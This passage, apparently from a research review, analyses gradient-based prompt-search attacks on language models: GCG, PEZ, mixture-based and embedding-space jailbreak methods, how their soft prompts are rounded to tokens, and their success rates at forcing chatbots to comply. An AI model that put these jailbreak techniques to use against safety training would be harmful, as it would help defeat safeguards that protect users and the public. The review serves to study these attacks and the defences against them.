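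*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same first-order formula to pairs of prompts that mean the same thing. The log-probability of an answer differs between the two prompts by about g · Δ, where Δ is the difference between the model's internal vectors for them. The error in this estimate grows with the squared length of Δ. Wording and style contribute to Δ as well as meaning, so two prompts with the same meaning can still produce different answers if the difference in wording lies along the gradient.

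The two properties do affect each other. Combining the estimate with its bound limits how much any swap can change the loss:

$$|L(e') - L(e)| \le \|g\|\,\|e' - e\| + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|e' - e\|^2.$$

Suppose two unrelated tokens lie 0.1 apart, the gradient has length 1, and the model's loss differs by 5 between them. Then β must be at least 980. If a table placed unrelated tokens side by side, the loss would have to be steep or sharply curved for the network to treat them differently, so semantic coherence may make it easier for the loss to be smooth. But a table with no semantic order can also avoid this problem. If its vectors are random and have thousands of dimensions, they are all about equally far apart, so no two tokens are close together, whether related or not.

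The same inequality limits how much a swap to a nearby token can lower the loss. With a gradient of length 1 and β = 2, a swap over a distance of 0.1 can lower the loss by at most 0.11. If the nearby token also has a similar meaning, the reduction may well be smaller.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on whole words, attacking a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also excluded other forms of the same word and very common words such as "the". With one or two swaps per review, they could change the label of only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. One of these swaps replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative review. The result fits the idea that swapping in a nearby word gains little, but all the restrictions applied together,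 so it doesn't show how much the similarity limit contributed.

Semantic neighbours don't always behave alike, either. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" may well be neighbours, yet swapping them reverses the verdict of a review. Training gives tokens similar embeddings when they behave similarly on average across the training text, but a prompt search uses one particular loss, which may depend on a difference that has little effect on that average.

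Large gains may therefore require swapping in a token whose embedding is far from the current one, where the estimate is least reliable. GCG compensates by computing the exact loss for many candidates. Semantic coherence could still help after such a swap succeeds. Suppose the loss is low for car makers and a search finds "Toyota". "Nissan" and "Mazda" may then be close enough for the next gradient to rank them accurately. If searches work this way, coherence makes it easier to refine a prompt, but the search can make its first large improvement without it.

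Even the distances in the table matter less to GCG than the error bound suggests. Recall the invertible matrix A that can rearrange an untied model's embeddings without changing the loss of any text prompt. It turns the gradient into $A^{-\top}g$, and the swap estimate becomes

$$(A^{-\top}g)\cdot(Ae' - Ae) = g \cdot (e' - e).$$

Applying A changes none of the estimates, so GCG would build the same shortlists and, with the same random draws, find the same prompts. This would hold even if A stretched the table so much that related tokens were no longer each other's nearest neighbours. A changes the distances and β, but not the actual error of each estimate, which depends on how close to linear the loss is along the line between the two tokens. A does change Xu and colleagues' cosine ranking and the results of any method that rounds free vectors to the nearest token. Closeness in the embedding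 table could therefore matter a great deal for Rumbelow and Watkins's method without explaining why GCG works.

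## Optimising free vectors and rounding them to tokens

GCG and related methods use actual tokens at every step. Rumbelow and Watkins instead optimise free vectors first and then have to find text that works as well as those vectors. Gradient descent usually gets the loss very low in the first stage, but most of that gain tends to be lost in the second. Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways to keep more of it.

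### Why free vectors reach low loss

Soft prompts became popular as a way to adapt a model to a task by training few parameters. In prompt tuning, which Brian Lester and colleagues introduced in 2021, the model's weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a short sequence of vectors in front of each input. Soft prompts can perform much better than prompts made of real tokens. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 Large sorted news stories into four topics with 58.3% accuracy without a learned prompt, 77.1% with ten optimised tokens and 92.8% with a soft prompt.

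One reason is that a free vector can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes 15.6 bits. A free vector in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each hold 20,480 bits, about 1,300 times as much. The model can't use all of these bits, but even a small fraction is more than a token offers. Free vectors are also easier to optimise. Each one can move exactly against its gradient, and all of them can move at once, whereas swapping a token can only replace its embedding with that of another token.

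Petrov et al. (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that a soft prompt can't change the relative attention pattern over the content, which is how much the model draws on one part of an input compared with another. It can only push the output of an attention layer in a fixed direction. A soft prompt can therefore bring out or combine skills the model already has, but it can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that soft prompts can be very effective, but also derives limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

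The extra capacity also lets a vector fit one loss too closely. Wen and colleagues optimised prompts with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and then used them in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The two models shared a text encoder, so they used the same input embedding space. On one set of target images, pictures generated from hard prompts had a similarity of 0.697 to their targets, compared with 0.408 for soft prompts. Hard prompts also scored higher on the other three sets.

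### Good vectors that round to unrelated text

If a soft prompt solves a task, its nearest tokens might be expected to say something about that task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by trying to make the two disagree. They picked a text with no connection to the task, and trained a soft prompt to do the task while staying close to the embeddings of that text. For a prompt of L vectors $p_k$ and target tokens $t_k$, the loss was

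$$L_{\text{task}}(p) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\|p_k - E[t_k]\|^2,$$

with γ usually set to 0.01. The search started from the embeddings of the unrelated text.

Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 target texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. The table gives averages over all the texts and three runs for each:

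| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained soft prompt | Accuracy, tied to unrelated text | Overlap of nearest tokens with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means one word is wrong. One soft prompt classified news stories with 89.2% accuracy, but its vectors rounded exactly to an instruction about combining two facts. Another, which graded film reviews, rounded to a line of code.

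Khashabi and colleagues wrote five correct descriptions of each task. Keeping the vectors near these descriptions reduced accuracy by about 1.5% on average, the same as keeping them near irrelevant texts. The loss of accuracy from staying near unrelated text also shrank as models grew, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Only very short prompts were hard to keep near a given text, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

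Some of the errors may be related to the task. In the published examples where the overlap was imperfect, "terrible", the usual label for the lowest of the five grades, replaced "passive" in a sentence about sheep, and "Category" appeared in the text for a news prompt. These vectors may have crossed into another token's cell because optimising for the task moved them towards related words. But "GoPro" also appeared, and a handful of examples is too few to tell.

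Khashabi and colleagues' explanation is that infinitely many vectors round to the same token, and a deep network can respond very differently to small differences among them. They defined the nearest token to a vector as the one with the highest dot product. Doubling a vector doubles all its dot products, so it still rounds to the same token. The vectors that round to a given token therefore form a cone that extends from the origin without limit, and a soft prompt's vectors can vary widely without changing the tokens they round to.

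These were deliberate searches for misleading vectors, so they don't show that an ordinary soft prompt would be equally misleading. But they expose a weakness in penalties like the one that Rumbelow and Watkins's method seems to need. A vector can have a small penalty and a low loss, but the low loss may come entirely from the vector's remaining offset from the token, and rounding removes that offset.

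More than a year before Rumbelow and Watkins published, Khashabi and colleagues also argued that if someone used gradients to find an input that makes a model answer "Joe Biden", the input would probably be neither fluent nor descriptive of him. This is a good objection to interpreting a free vector by its nearest tokens. It has less force against a finished hard prompt, which is made of tokens and so has no offset from them. The tokens produce the prompt's whole effect, although they may do so for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

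Without a penalty, soft prompts tend to end up far from any token. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that they occupy regions distinct from those that contain natural language, and warned that direct comparisons with words may mislead. In an example from the research page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the tokens nearest to a soft prompt trained to make answers concise were "London", the Bengali for "of individuals", the Chinese for "to intimidate" and the Korean for "became", all at cosine similarities of around 0.09. In a space of a few thousand dimensions, a random direction would be about as similar to its nearest token.

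### Rounding after every step

Rounding more often could keep the vectors from drifting too far from tokens. In the simplest version, the search rounds each vector after every gradient step and continues from the rounded vectors. Wen and colleagues compared two methods of this kind. One was a variant of AutoPrompt that uses plain gradient descent. The other, FluentPrompt, adds random noise to each step to help the search explore, and penalises text to which the model assigns low probability.

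Rounding after a gradient step is closely related to the swap estimate. From a token with embedding e and gradient g, a step of size γ leads to the vector e − γg. Multiplying out the squared distance from there to another embedding e′ shows that the nearest token is the one that minimises

$$g \cdot (e' - e) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|e' - e\|^2.$$

The first term is the swap estimate, and the second penalises distance. If γ equals 1/β, the sum is exactly the worst case that the error bound allows. With the right step size, rounding therefore corrects the plain estimate's tendency to favour distant tokens.

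In the two-token example from the discussion of that bound, the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 0). The near token at (0.4, 0.1) would lower the loss, and the far token at (1.5, 1.0) would raise it. With a step of 0.5, the free vector lands on (0.5, 0) and rounds to the near token, although the far token has the better plain estimate. It would round back to the current token with a step below about 0.21, and to the far token with a step above 1.4.

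Small steps are a serious problem for methods that round every time, because each step starts again from the same token with the same gradient, and the search stalls. PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues proposed, avoids this by keeping the free vector as a running total:

1. Round each free vector to the nearest token.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient at the rounded tokens.
3. Apply that gradient to the free vectors, and leave them unrounded.
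4. Repeat, and round once more at the end.

In the example, steps of 0.1 would take the free vector to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.3 it would round to the near token. The idea comes from training networks whose weights can take only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of each weight gives higher accuracy than rounding the weight itself.

As long as the rounded prompt and the training examples stay the same, the gradient does too, and the free vector moves in a straight line. It reaches the cell of a token at distance r after travelling

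$$\frac{r}{2c},$$

where c is the cosine similarity between the swap and the direction −g. The token with the smallest value of r/c comes first, so closeness counts as well as direction. If GPT-J's tokens were spread evenly and the gradient pointed in a random direction, the free vector would have to travel about 14, ten times the distance between two typical tokens, before it rounded to anything new. A token half as far away at the same angle would need half the travel. This is the clearest reason to expect semantic coherence to matter for methods that round: they try close tokens first, and coherence makes those tokens related.

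PEZ still fell between 5 and 16 percentage points short of the soft prompt. These are accuracies for GPT-2 Large with ten tokens or vectors:

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt with gradient descent | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

On the two review tasks, PEZ was no better than methods that round at every step. On news, it was about 2.5 percentage points better than those methods, but almost 16 points worse than the soft prompt. Part of the gap between PEZ and the soft prompt must come from the limited capacity of ten tokens, which no search method could overcome. Another part may come from PEZ itself, because its free vector adds up gradients from prompts that the search has since abandoned, and because PEZ, unlike GCG, doesn't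 test a batch of candidates before it accepts a change.

### Mixtures of tokens

A different remedy restricts where the vectors may go in the first place. Each position gets a list of weights, one per token, which are never negative and add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i E[i], \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the tokens and whose interior points are mixtures of them. The search moves through the triangle and should finish at a corner.

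Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, take a gradient step in the weights and then move back to the closest point of the simplex. This means subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. Suppose a step gives three tokens the weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, which add up to 1.25. Subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.7, 0.3 and −0.05, and the last becomes zero. Poor candidates drop out in this way without any extra rule. A second adjustment aims to keep the mixtures concentrated, as measured by

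$$1 - \sum_i w_i^2,$$

which is 0 for a single token and 0.42 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3. After every step, the method rounds each position to the token with the largest weight, computes the true loss of that hard prompt and remembers the best one so far.

On Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, the search reached its goal within a minute in 87% of cases, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for an older mixture method. Geisler and colleagues judged success by matching phrases in the responses. The search ran 28 steps a second, compared with 0.3 for GCG. Most of the improvement over the older method came from how they set up the mixtures. Adding the concentration step to the rest of the method lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01, so it may have made no difference.

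In one run on another model, the search narrowed about 65,000 candidates per position to about 10. With 20 positions, that still leaves $10^{20}$ possible hard prompts, and rounding tests only one of them per step. Geisler and colleagues observed that many steps can pass before a better hard prompt appears, and concluded that good hard prompts are much harder to find than good mixtures.

Dense mixtures, in which many tokens have some weight, are especially hard to round. A mixture has far more weights than the input vector has dimensions, so many different mixtures produce the same vector. They all have the same loss, but their largest weights may belong to different tokens. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that the loss rose sharply when they rounded such mixtures directly.

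They responded by limiting how many tokens each mixture may contain, and tightening the limit as the search succeeds. After every step, a position keeps only its S largest weights, with

$$S = e^{\,\text{number of target tokens the model still gets wrong}}.$$

With eleven wrong, S is almost 60,000, which has no effect because Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens. With three wrong, S is about 20. With one wrong, it is 2.7, so in a 20-token prompt, 14 positions can keep three tokens each and 6 can keep two. With none wrong, every position must hold a single token.

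Hu and colleagues also avoid softmax, which some earlier methods use to produce the weights. Under softmax, the slope for a token is proportional to the token's current weight, so a token with a weight near zero can hardly recover. Setting the weight directly to zero leaves its slope intact, so the token can come back at the next step.

Their method succeeded on 96.2% of 520 test requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and used slightly less computation. But it slowed down when the loss was already low, which they attribute to its large fixed step size. They made the search more efficient by running 8 searches in parallel instead of 16 and, if none succeeded, handing the best prompt to GCG for a final 100 steps. The rule for S may add to the difficulty, because it counts a target token as correct once it is the model's top choice, even if its probability is only 0.3. Ten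 target tokens at that probability would give a total loss of 12, although the rule would already have reduced every position to one token.

Neither method measures distance in the embedding space when it rounds. In the space of weights, all tokens are equally far apart, so "Nissan" is no closer to "Toyota" than to "although". In an untied model, applying the invertible matrix A to the embeddings can change which tokens are neighbours, but it would not affect either search, because the network undoes the change to every mixture. Mixture methods can therefore lead from free vectors to working text without relying on related tokens being close together.

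### Pulling vectors back towards the tokens

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, return to free vectors with a simpler penalty. They add

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \|e_k - \bar e\|^2$$

to the loss, where $\bar e$ is the average token embedding, and round once at the end to the nearest token by Euclidean distance. Since the average embedding in Llama 2 is close to zero, they could use ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the vectors a little at each step, in place of the penalty.

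On 200 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, the method succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a similar search without the penalty. On four other models, the penalised search did 2.5 to 3.5 times as well as the unpenalised one. Keeping the vectors from moving far away evidently helps a great deal when they are rounded at the end.

Chacko and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that tokens cluster near the average, which is doubtful as a general rule. In GPT-J, the tokens near the centroid are mainly odd ones such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", and a vector pulled most of the way there would round to one of them. The pull has to be strong enough to keep the vector within range of ordinary tokens but weak enough to let it keep a distinct direction. The penalty does not favour a vector near a token over one between two tokens, so most of the risk in the final rounding remains.

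Their comparison with other methods also needs caution. On the same model, GCG succeeded on only 10% of requests in their tests but on 53.8% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Success rates depend on the requests, the grading and the computation allowed, so neither set of results can rank the methods reliably.

### One vector and its nearest token

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest recent measurement of how much rounding degrades an optimised vector. They optimised a single free vector, placed in front of a maths problem, to change how a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reasons. The vector had the intended effect on all 50 problems in a first test, but replacing it with the nearest token typically returned the loss to its level before optimisation.

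To find out why, they trained two such vectors from different random starts and tested points on the line between them:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_1 + \alpha\,e_2.$$

The loss was low at both ends of the line and fairly stable around them. Zhang and colleagues then rounded every point on the line to its nearest token, and the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends. They concluded that rounding moves a vector out of the surrounding region where the loss stays low.

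If so, a vector that tolerates larger changes should survive rounding. To test this, they added random noise to the vector during training, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per number, ten times the spread of the numbers in the model's embedding table. Training still succeeded, but the vector still failed once rounded. Next they rounded the vector every 300 steps and carried on training from the token. The loss jumped at each rounding and then recovered, but the jumps didn't get smaller. Measuring distance differently, or reducing the number of dimensions before looking for the nearest token, didn't help either.

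In 4,096 dimensions, noise of 0.2 per number has a length of about 13, while a token embedding with the table's typical spread has a length of about 1.3. The vector could evidently withstand random changes much longer than a token embedding, but not replacement by one. The likely reason, as with the words in GPT-J that kept their definitions under random noise, is that adding noise leaves the original vector intact as a component of the result. Rounding to a token in an unrelated direction removes nearly all of that component. Tolerance therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, and making a solution robust to noise doesn't make it robust to rounding.

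Another possible explanation is that no single token can do what the vector did, in which case the failure is not caused by rounding to the wrong one. Testing every token in the vocabulary would show which explanation is right, and would be feasible because there is only one position to fill.

### Translating a soft prompt instead of rounding it

Looking for the nearest tokens may be the wrong way to find text that does the same job as a soft prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) instead has the model describe the soft prompt. It inserts the internal activity that the soft prompt causes at one layer into another prompt that asks for a description. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that this method depends heavily on the choice of layers, and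 that most choices produce nonsense.

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator instead. They made soft prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, covering thousands of small tasks, and then trained a copy of that model to turn each soft prompt into a written description of its task. One translator learned from 5,500 artificial classification tasks, each with five related labels such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula". On tasks it had not trained on, it named 80% of the correct labels on average. Given a soft prompt for sorting news into four topics, it named all four, followed by irrelevant words such as "contracts" and "deals".

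A second translator handled more varied tasks. Kongsomjit and colleagues used its descriptions as prompts, which kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. This modest result shows that a soft prompt can carry information about its task that the nearest tokens don't reveal. However, the translator learned from descriptions of the tasks, not from information about the vectors themselves. If a soft prompt worked through some trick that its task description doesn't mention, nothing in the translator's training would have led it to report the trick.

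### Testing and training with free vectors

Anyone who has a model's weights can feed vectors straight into the network, so for open-weight models a harmful soft prompt is a threat even if it is never converted to text. Leo Schwinn and colleagues examined such attacks in 2024. According to Chacko and colleagues, Schwinn's team adjusted all the vectors at once by gradient descent and found this more efficient than searching over tokens, but the results couldn't be turned into usable text.

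Free vectors also suit stress tests, because every hard prompt is a special case of a soft prompt of the same length:

$$\min_{\text{soft prompts}} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{hard prompts}} L.$$

If no soft prompt of a given length can produce a behaviour, no hard prompt of that length can either. A failed search does not prove that no soft prompt works, because gradient descent may miss the best vectors. A successful search is also weak evidence that a text prompt would work, because free vectors can force many outputs that no short text would produce.

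Counting the vectors needed can make the test more informative. A LessWrong post, *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance*, proposes soft prompts as a measure of how far a model is from a given behaviour, and demonstrates this in language, chess and pathfinding. A behaviour the model already tends towards should need fewer vectors than one the prompt has to supply.

Developers can also train a model to resist free vectors. Searching for real tokens at every training step would take far too long, but a few gradient steps on the input embeddings are quick. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters this way in 2024, and reported that the models also resisted attacks made of real tokens, including GCG. This is somewhat unexpected, because free vectors usually lie far from the embeddings of real tokens.

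The robustness a model gains from training on continuous perturbations seems to transfer only partly to token attacks. In 2025, Csaba Dékány and colleagues argued in *MixAT* that this training misses some weaknesses that token attacks exploit, and they combined it with training on token attacks. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on perturbed embeddings but tested it only against changes to vectors, so their results don't show whether the benefit extends to changed words.

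Training on real tokens can also leave a model open to some attacks. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the chatbot Zephyr that its developers had trained against token attacks. GCG and other earlier token searches almost never succeeded against it, but the sparse-mixture search succeeded in 26.5% of cases, also using hard prompts. The model had apparently become resistant to the prompts that GCG tends to find, but not to some others.

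## Experiments on whether gradients pick good swaps

GCG may find good prompts because the gradient shortlists good tokens or because of the exact evaluation that follows. To separate these explanations, researchers have compared the gradient's ranking of tokens with the true ranking, and have replaced the gradient with a rough prediction or random choice.

### The 2023 comparison

When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, they compared it with AutoPrompt, PEZ and a method called GBDA, which comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). GBDA keeps a score θ for every token at every position, and turns the scores into a mixture of tokens with a function called the Gumbel-softmax:

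$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_i + \epsilon_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\theta_j + \epsilon_j)/T\big)}$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. When $T$ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the mixture is almost a single token drawn at random from the vocabulary, but gradients can still adjust the scores.

Each search had to make a chatbot produce an exact string, about 16 tokens long on average, using a prompt of 20 tokens and 500 steps. These are the results for 100 strings:

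| Method | Vicuna 7B: success | Vicuna 7B: loss | Llama 2 7B Chat: success | Llama 2 7B Chat: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

GBDA and PEZ each ran 16 searches in parallel for every string, so each computed 8,000 gradients, while GCG computed 500. But GCG tested 512 candidates at every step, or 256,000 in all. GBDA and PEZ, which relied most on gradients and tested the fewest candidates, never succeeded. Their failure can't be attributed entirely to the lack of testing, because they also have to turn mixtures or free vectors into tokens, and GCG used far more computation overall.

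AutoPrompt and GCG allow a cleaner comparison. Both used the same gradient ranking, shortlisted 256 tokens per position and evaluated 512 candidates per step. AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, so it gains little if that position already holds a good token. It also tests at most 256 different candidates, because all 512 draws come from the same shortlist. GCG draws from the shortlists for all 20 positions, which contain 5,120 tokens in total. Its higher success rate on Vicuna, 88% compared with AutoPrompt's 25%, therefore came from testing different swaps rather than from a better gradient.

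The gap was much smaller on an easier goal, where any compliant response counted as a success. AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna and GCG 99%. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 56%.

### Ranking every token

The most direct check on the swap estimate is to compute the true loss for every possible replacement and see whether the gradient ranks the tokens in the same order. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Functional Homotopy* at four random positions in each of 20 prompts. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of tokens common to the top d of both rankings and averages it over every d, so identical rankings score 1.

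| Model | Gradient ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

Wang and colleagues report that the gradient typically scores above 0.90 for image classifiers. But they conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than random choice, and they attribute this to the long distances between tokens, which make the estimate less accurate.

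The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Rank-biased overlap usually gives most of its weight to the top of the list, but two random shortlists of 256 tokens from Llama 2's 32,000 share only about two, so random rankings should then score close to 0. A score of 0.50 is what an even average over all depths gives:

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{d=1}^{V}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top d tokens of the two rankings. For unrelated rankings, each term is about d/V and the average is one half. Because the average weights every depth equally, a gradient that ranked Llama 2's best 256 tokens perfectly and the rest at random would score only about 0.53. The result is good evidence that the gradient is bad at ranking the whole vocabulary, but GCG only needs a decent shortlist.

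### Searching for text that activates a feature

In *ADAPT* (February 2026), João Cardoso and two colleagues looked more closely at the shortlist. They searched for prompts of about ten tokens that activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B as strongly as possible. The features are directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions out of about 16,000. Each direction tends to respond to one pattern, such as text about Marvel films or words like "bit" and "little".

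Some features respond to only one token, so the search may have to find that token among 256,000 with little to guide it.

To test the gradient, the researchers took the best and worst of GCG's six runs on each of 50 features. From the intermediate prompts in those runs, they generated 64 new candidates with tokens from the gradient's top 1,024, and another 64 by "logit swaps", which draw a replacement from the model's predictions for that position without using the gradient. They then recorded where the successful swaps stood in the gradient's ranking.

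Tokens throughout the top 1,024 improved the prompt about equally often, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. GCG makes only the best swap in each batch, so it benefits more from a few large improvements than from many small ones, and drawing more often from the top ranks might help.

The gradient seems to work as a coarse filter that finds a promising part of the vocabulary but can't reliably order the tokens within it. Improvements were spread evenly within the shortlist, but the shortlist is already a selection of 0.4% of the vocabulary. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the tokens that the gradient ranked higher included more of the improvements.

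The filter also excludes useful swaps. Many of the logit swaps that improved the prompt were in the middle of the gradient's ranking, so GCG would never have tried them. Others were at the very bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient ranked certain common tokens higher than chance would explain, and ranked others too low even though they improved the prompt. Xu and colleagues criticise the gradient's preference for long moves, but that preference doesn't explain the tokens at the bottom, since a token with a short vector should land in the middle.

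The researchers also compared whole searches by GCG and BEAST on 486 features. BEAST, a gradient-free method, builds a prompt from left to right by adding likely next tokens and keeping the best partial prompts. GCG found a stronger activation for 56.4% of the features, and BEAST won on most of the rest. GCG did better on features from early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last layers.

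The researchers' own method, also called ADAPT, starts with a gradient-free beam search and then uses gradient swaps and logit swaps with equal probability. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%. ADAPT also keeps groups of prompts apart to stop them all converging on one solution, so the logit swaps may not be the only reason for its lead.

Results also depended heavily on chance and the starting prompt. The researchers ran GCG three times from the same prompt on each of 50 mostly difficult features. The gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the strongest activation in a reference dataset. A starting prompt written by the model gave better results than random tokens in 62% of cases.

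A better search also produced prompts that made more sense. Three raters, one of them an author, graded prompts for 60 features on how clearly they showed the feature's pattern. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Among GCG's prompts, those that activated the feature more strongly tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). Penalising improbable text did not significantly change GCG's ratings. The raters had seen an explanation and examples of each feature, so they knew what to look for.

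### Random tokens in place of the gradient's choices

Comparing rankings can't settle how much a search loses without the gradient. For that, Wang and colleagues ran a version of the search that proposes random tokens and still keeps the best one after exact evaluation. They tested it on 200 requests, with these success rates:

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | Random tokens, 500 steps | GCG, 1,000 steps | Random tokens, 1,000 steps |
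|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 98.5% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5% | 33.5% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.5% | 28.0% | 63.5% | 37.5% |

On Vicuna and Mistral, the gradient made no practical difference. On the two Llama models, it clearly helped at an equal number of steps. But a step with a gradient took 85% longer, so 500 steps of GCG took about as long as 925 steps with random tokens. At roughly equal time, random tokens did about as well on Llama 3 (47.0% against 44.5%, a difference of five requests). They still did much worse on Llama 2 (37.5% against 53.5%), so the gradient's contribution there was more than marginal.

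Some of that contribution may instead come from how the random search chooses positions. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the search fixes one position and tries tokens only there, as AutoPrompt does. The 2023 comparison suggests that this restriction alone can greatly lower success. A cleaner test would draw random tokens across all positions and leave the rest of GCG unchanged.

A simple calculation suggests why the gradient matters for some models and not others. If each candidate has a probability q of improving the prompt, the chance that at least one of B candidates does so is

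$$1 - (1-q)^B.$$

Suppose the gradient doubles q, and the search tests 512 candidates. If q rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of progress rises from 99.4% to almost 100%, which hardly matters. If q rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the chance rises from 5% to 10%, and the search advances about twice as fast. Testing many candidates can therefore replace the gradient only when good swaps are common.

Wang and colleagues also made random swaps far more effective by first fine-tuning the model so that the target becomes easy to reach, saving intermediate versions along the way. Their method then searches on an easy version and carries the result back through the saved versions to the original model. With random swaps, this succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Llama 2 within 1,000 steps, compared with 63.5% for GCG. The method uses gradients to change the model's weights, but not to choose tokens.

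They also prove that prompt search is NP-hard for networks in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. A search that succeeds on real language models must therefore benefit from some structure in them. For random swaps, that structure probably lies in how the loss responds to single changes. If replacing one token usually preserves much of the other tokens' effect, small improvements can accumulate. The structure can't be the distances between embeddings, because a search with random swaps never uses the embedding table.

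This is hard to reconcile with the word "only" in Rumbelow and Watkins's claim, although their own method may still depend on closeness.

### How accurate the gradient has to be

Ciosek and colleagues, who predict the gradient from a model's internal activity, tested in May 2026 whether GCG suffers from the errors in the prediction. They gave each search only 25 steps and a shortlist of 64 tokens per position. They also included a blind baseline, which fills the same positions with random tokens and uses the result without any search. These are the success rates on two sets of requests, HarmBench (320 requests) and JailbreakBench (100):

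| Model and test set | Blind random tokens | GCG, predicted gradient | GCG, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did as well as the exact one within the margin of error, and the search ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. On Qwen3 4B, a newer model from 2025, neither version got above 5%.

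The prediction was probably quite rough. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5 3B, predicted gradients had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the exact ones, which is an angle of about 66 degrees. That is still much better than chance in so many dimensions.

The same paper also includes attacks that move the input vectors directly along the gradient, without testing candidates. Errors in the predicted gradient made these attacks much less successful. On Qwen2.5 3B, ten steps along the exact gradient succeeded for 72.1% of HarmBench requests, compared with 18.7% for ten steps along the predicted gradient. These attacks and the ones that test candidates used separately trained predictors, so they can only be compared loosely, but the contrast between them is what one would expect if exact evaluation corrects the gradient's mistakes.

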